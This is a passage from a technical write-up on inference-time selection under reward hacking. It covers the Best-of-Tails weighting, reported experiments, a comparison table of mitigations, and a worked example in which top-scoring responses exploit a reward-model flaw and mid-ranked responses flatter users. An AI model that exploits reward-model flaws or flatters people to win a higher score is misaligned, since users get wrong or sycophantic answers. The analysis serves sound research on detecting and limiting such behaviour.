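1. Draw N responses and rescale their scores so that the highest possible score is 1.
2. Take the top K scores, with K about √N. For each, compute the logarithm of (1 − the next score below the top K)/(1 − this score). The average, κ, is the Hill estimate of how heavy the tail is.
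3. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a fixed constant, such as the median κ over prompts.
4. Sample one response with weights [1 + (α − 1) × score/T]^(1/(α − 1)), where T is a fixed temperature.

When α is near 1 the weights are nearly exponential, and at α = 2 they are linear. With T = 0.1, a response that scores 1 gets 148 times the weight of one that scores 0.5 with exponential weights, but only 1.8 times with linear weights. Hsu and colleagues derive error bounds that favor linear weights for prompts where many responses score close to the maximum, and exponential weights where high scores are rare.

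They tested Best-of-Tails with N up to 1,024 on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions. With ordinary and soft best-of-N, true reward often rose and then fell. Pessimism avoided the fall but levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached higher true reward than pessimism and, by their account, avoided the later decline. They note that κ is noisy below N = 50, that the formula for α is a heuristic, and that a distribution with several peaks can distort the estimate. An outlier cluster can produce such a distribution.

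More fundamentally, Best-of-Tails and any other method that uses only scores must treat the original outlier example and the swapped one alike, because their scores are the same. They do so even though the top responses all show the unwanted behavior in one example and are free of it in the other.

Gui and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They used the spread of the top scores to predict where a cap would help, but the predictions were no better than guessing (AUC 0.355, interval 0.13 to 0.59). The combined distribution of scores doesn't show how correct and wrong answers compare at the top.

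This result counts against score-only diagnosis, but it isn't a test of Best-of-Tails. Spread and κ measure different things. If the top three scores fall short of the maximum by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the fourth by 0.4, κ is 0.79. If all the shortfalls are a hundred times smaller, the spread shrinks a hundredfold and κ is still 0.79. Spread was also meant to predict which reward models would fail on a task, while κ adjusts the weights for a single prompt. Gui and colleagues couldn't run Best-of-Tails or inference-time pessimism because their data lacked a known maximum score and the base policies' probabilities.

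### Protecting quality and protecting against a behavior

The methods differ in what a developer must know to use them, and in what they protect.

| Method | What it needs | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on a behavior | a detector that holds up under optimization, and exponential moments at the final β | the named behavior, up to its base rate |
| HedgeTune, soft best-of-N or a cap on N | labels for a pool of scored responses | whatever the labels measure |
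| Inference-time pessimism | a proxy with small average error, and labels to choose c | true quality |
| Best-of-Tails | a known maximum score, and some validation to set T and κ₀ | true quality, if the shape of the scores reflects their errors |

The cap that is best for quality can be the worst for a behavior such as flattery. Suppose the lowest-scoring 49.5% of responses to a question are wrong and blunt. Of the next 50%, 90% are correct and, independently, 80% flatter the user. The top 0.5% exploit a flaw in the reward model and are also wrong and blunt.

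| N | Correct | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 40% |
| 7 | 86% | 77% |
| 138 | 45% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.5% |

A developer who labels only correctness would cap N at 7, where flattery peaks. Labeling flattery too would reveal the problem, but changing N would not solve it, because flattery stays at or below its base rate only when N is 1 or at least 138, and none of those values improves accuracy.

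A penalty can help here because it changes the ranking. If a reliable detector moves every flattering response to the bottom, the correct and blunt answers lie just below the flawed top 0.5%. Accuracy then peaks at 74% near N = 29, with almost no flattery. The developer gives up 12 points of accuracy and draws four times as many responses. A cap is still necessary because the penalty doesn't affect the flawed responses at the top, which are again selected more than 99% of the time by N = 1,000.
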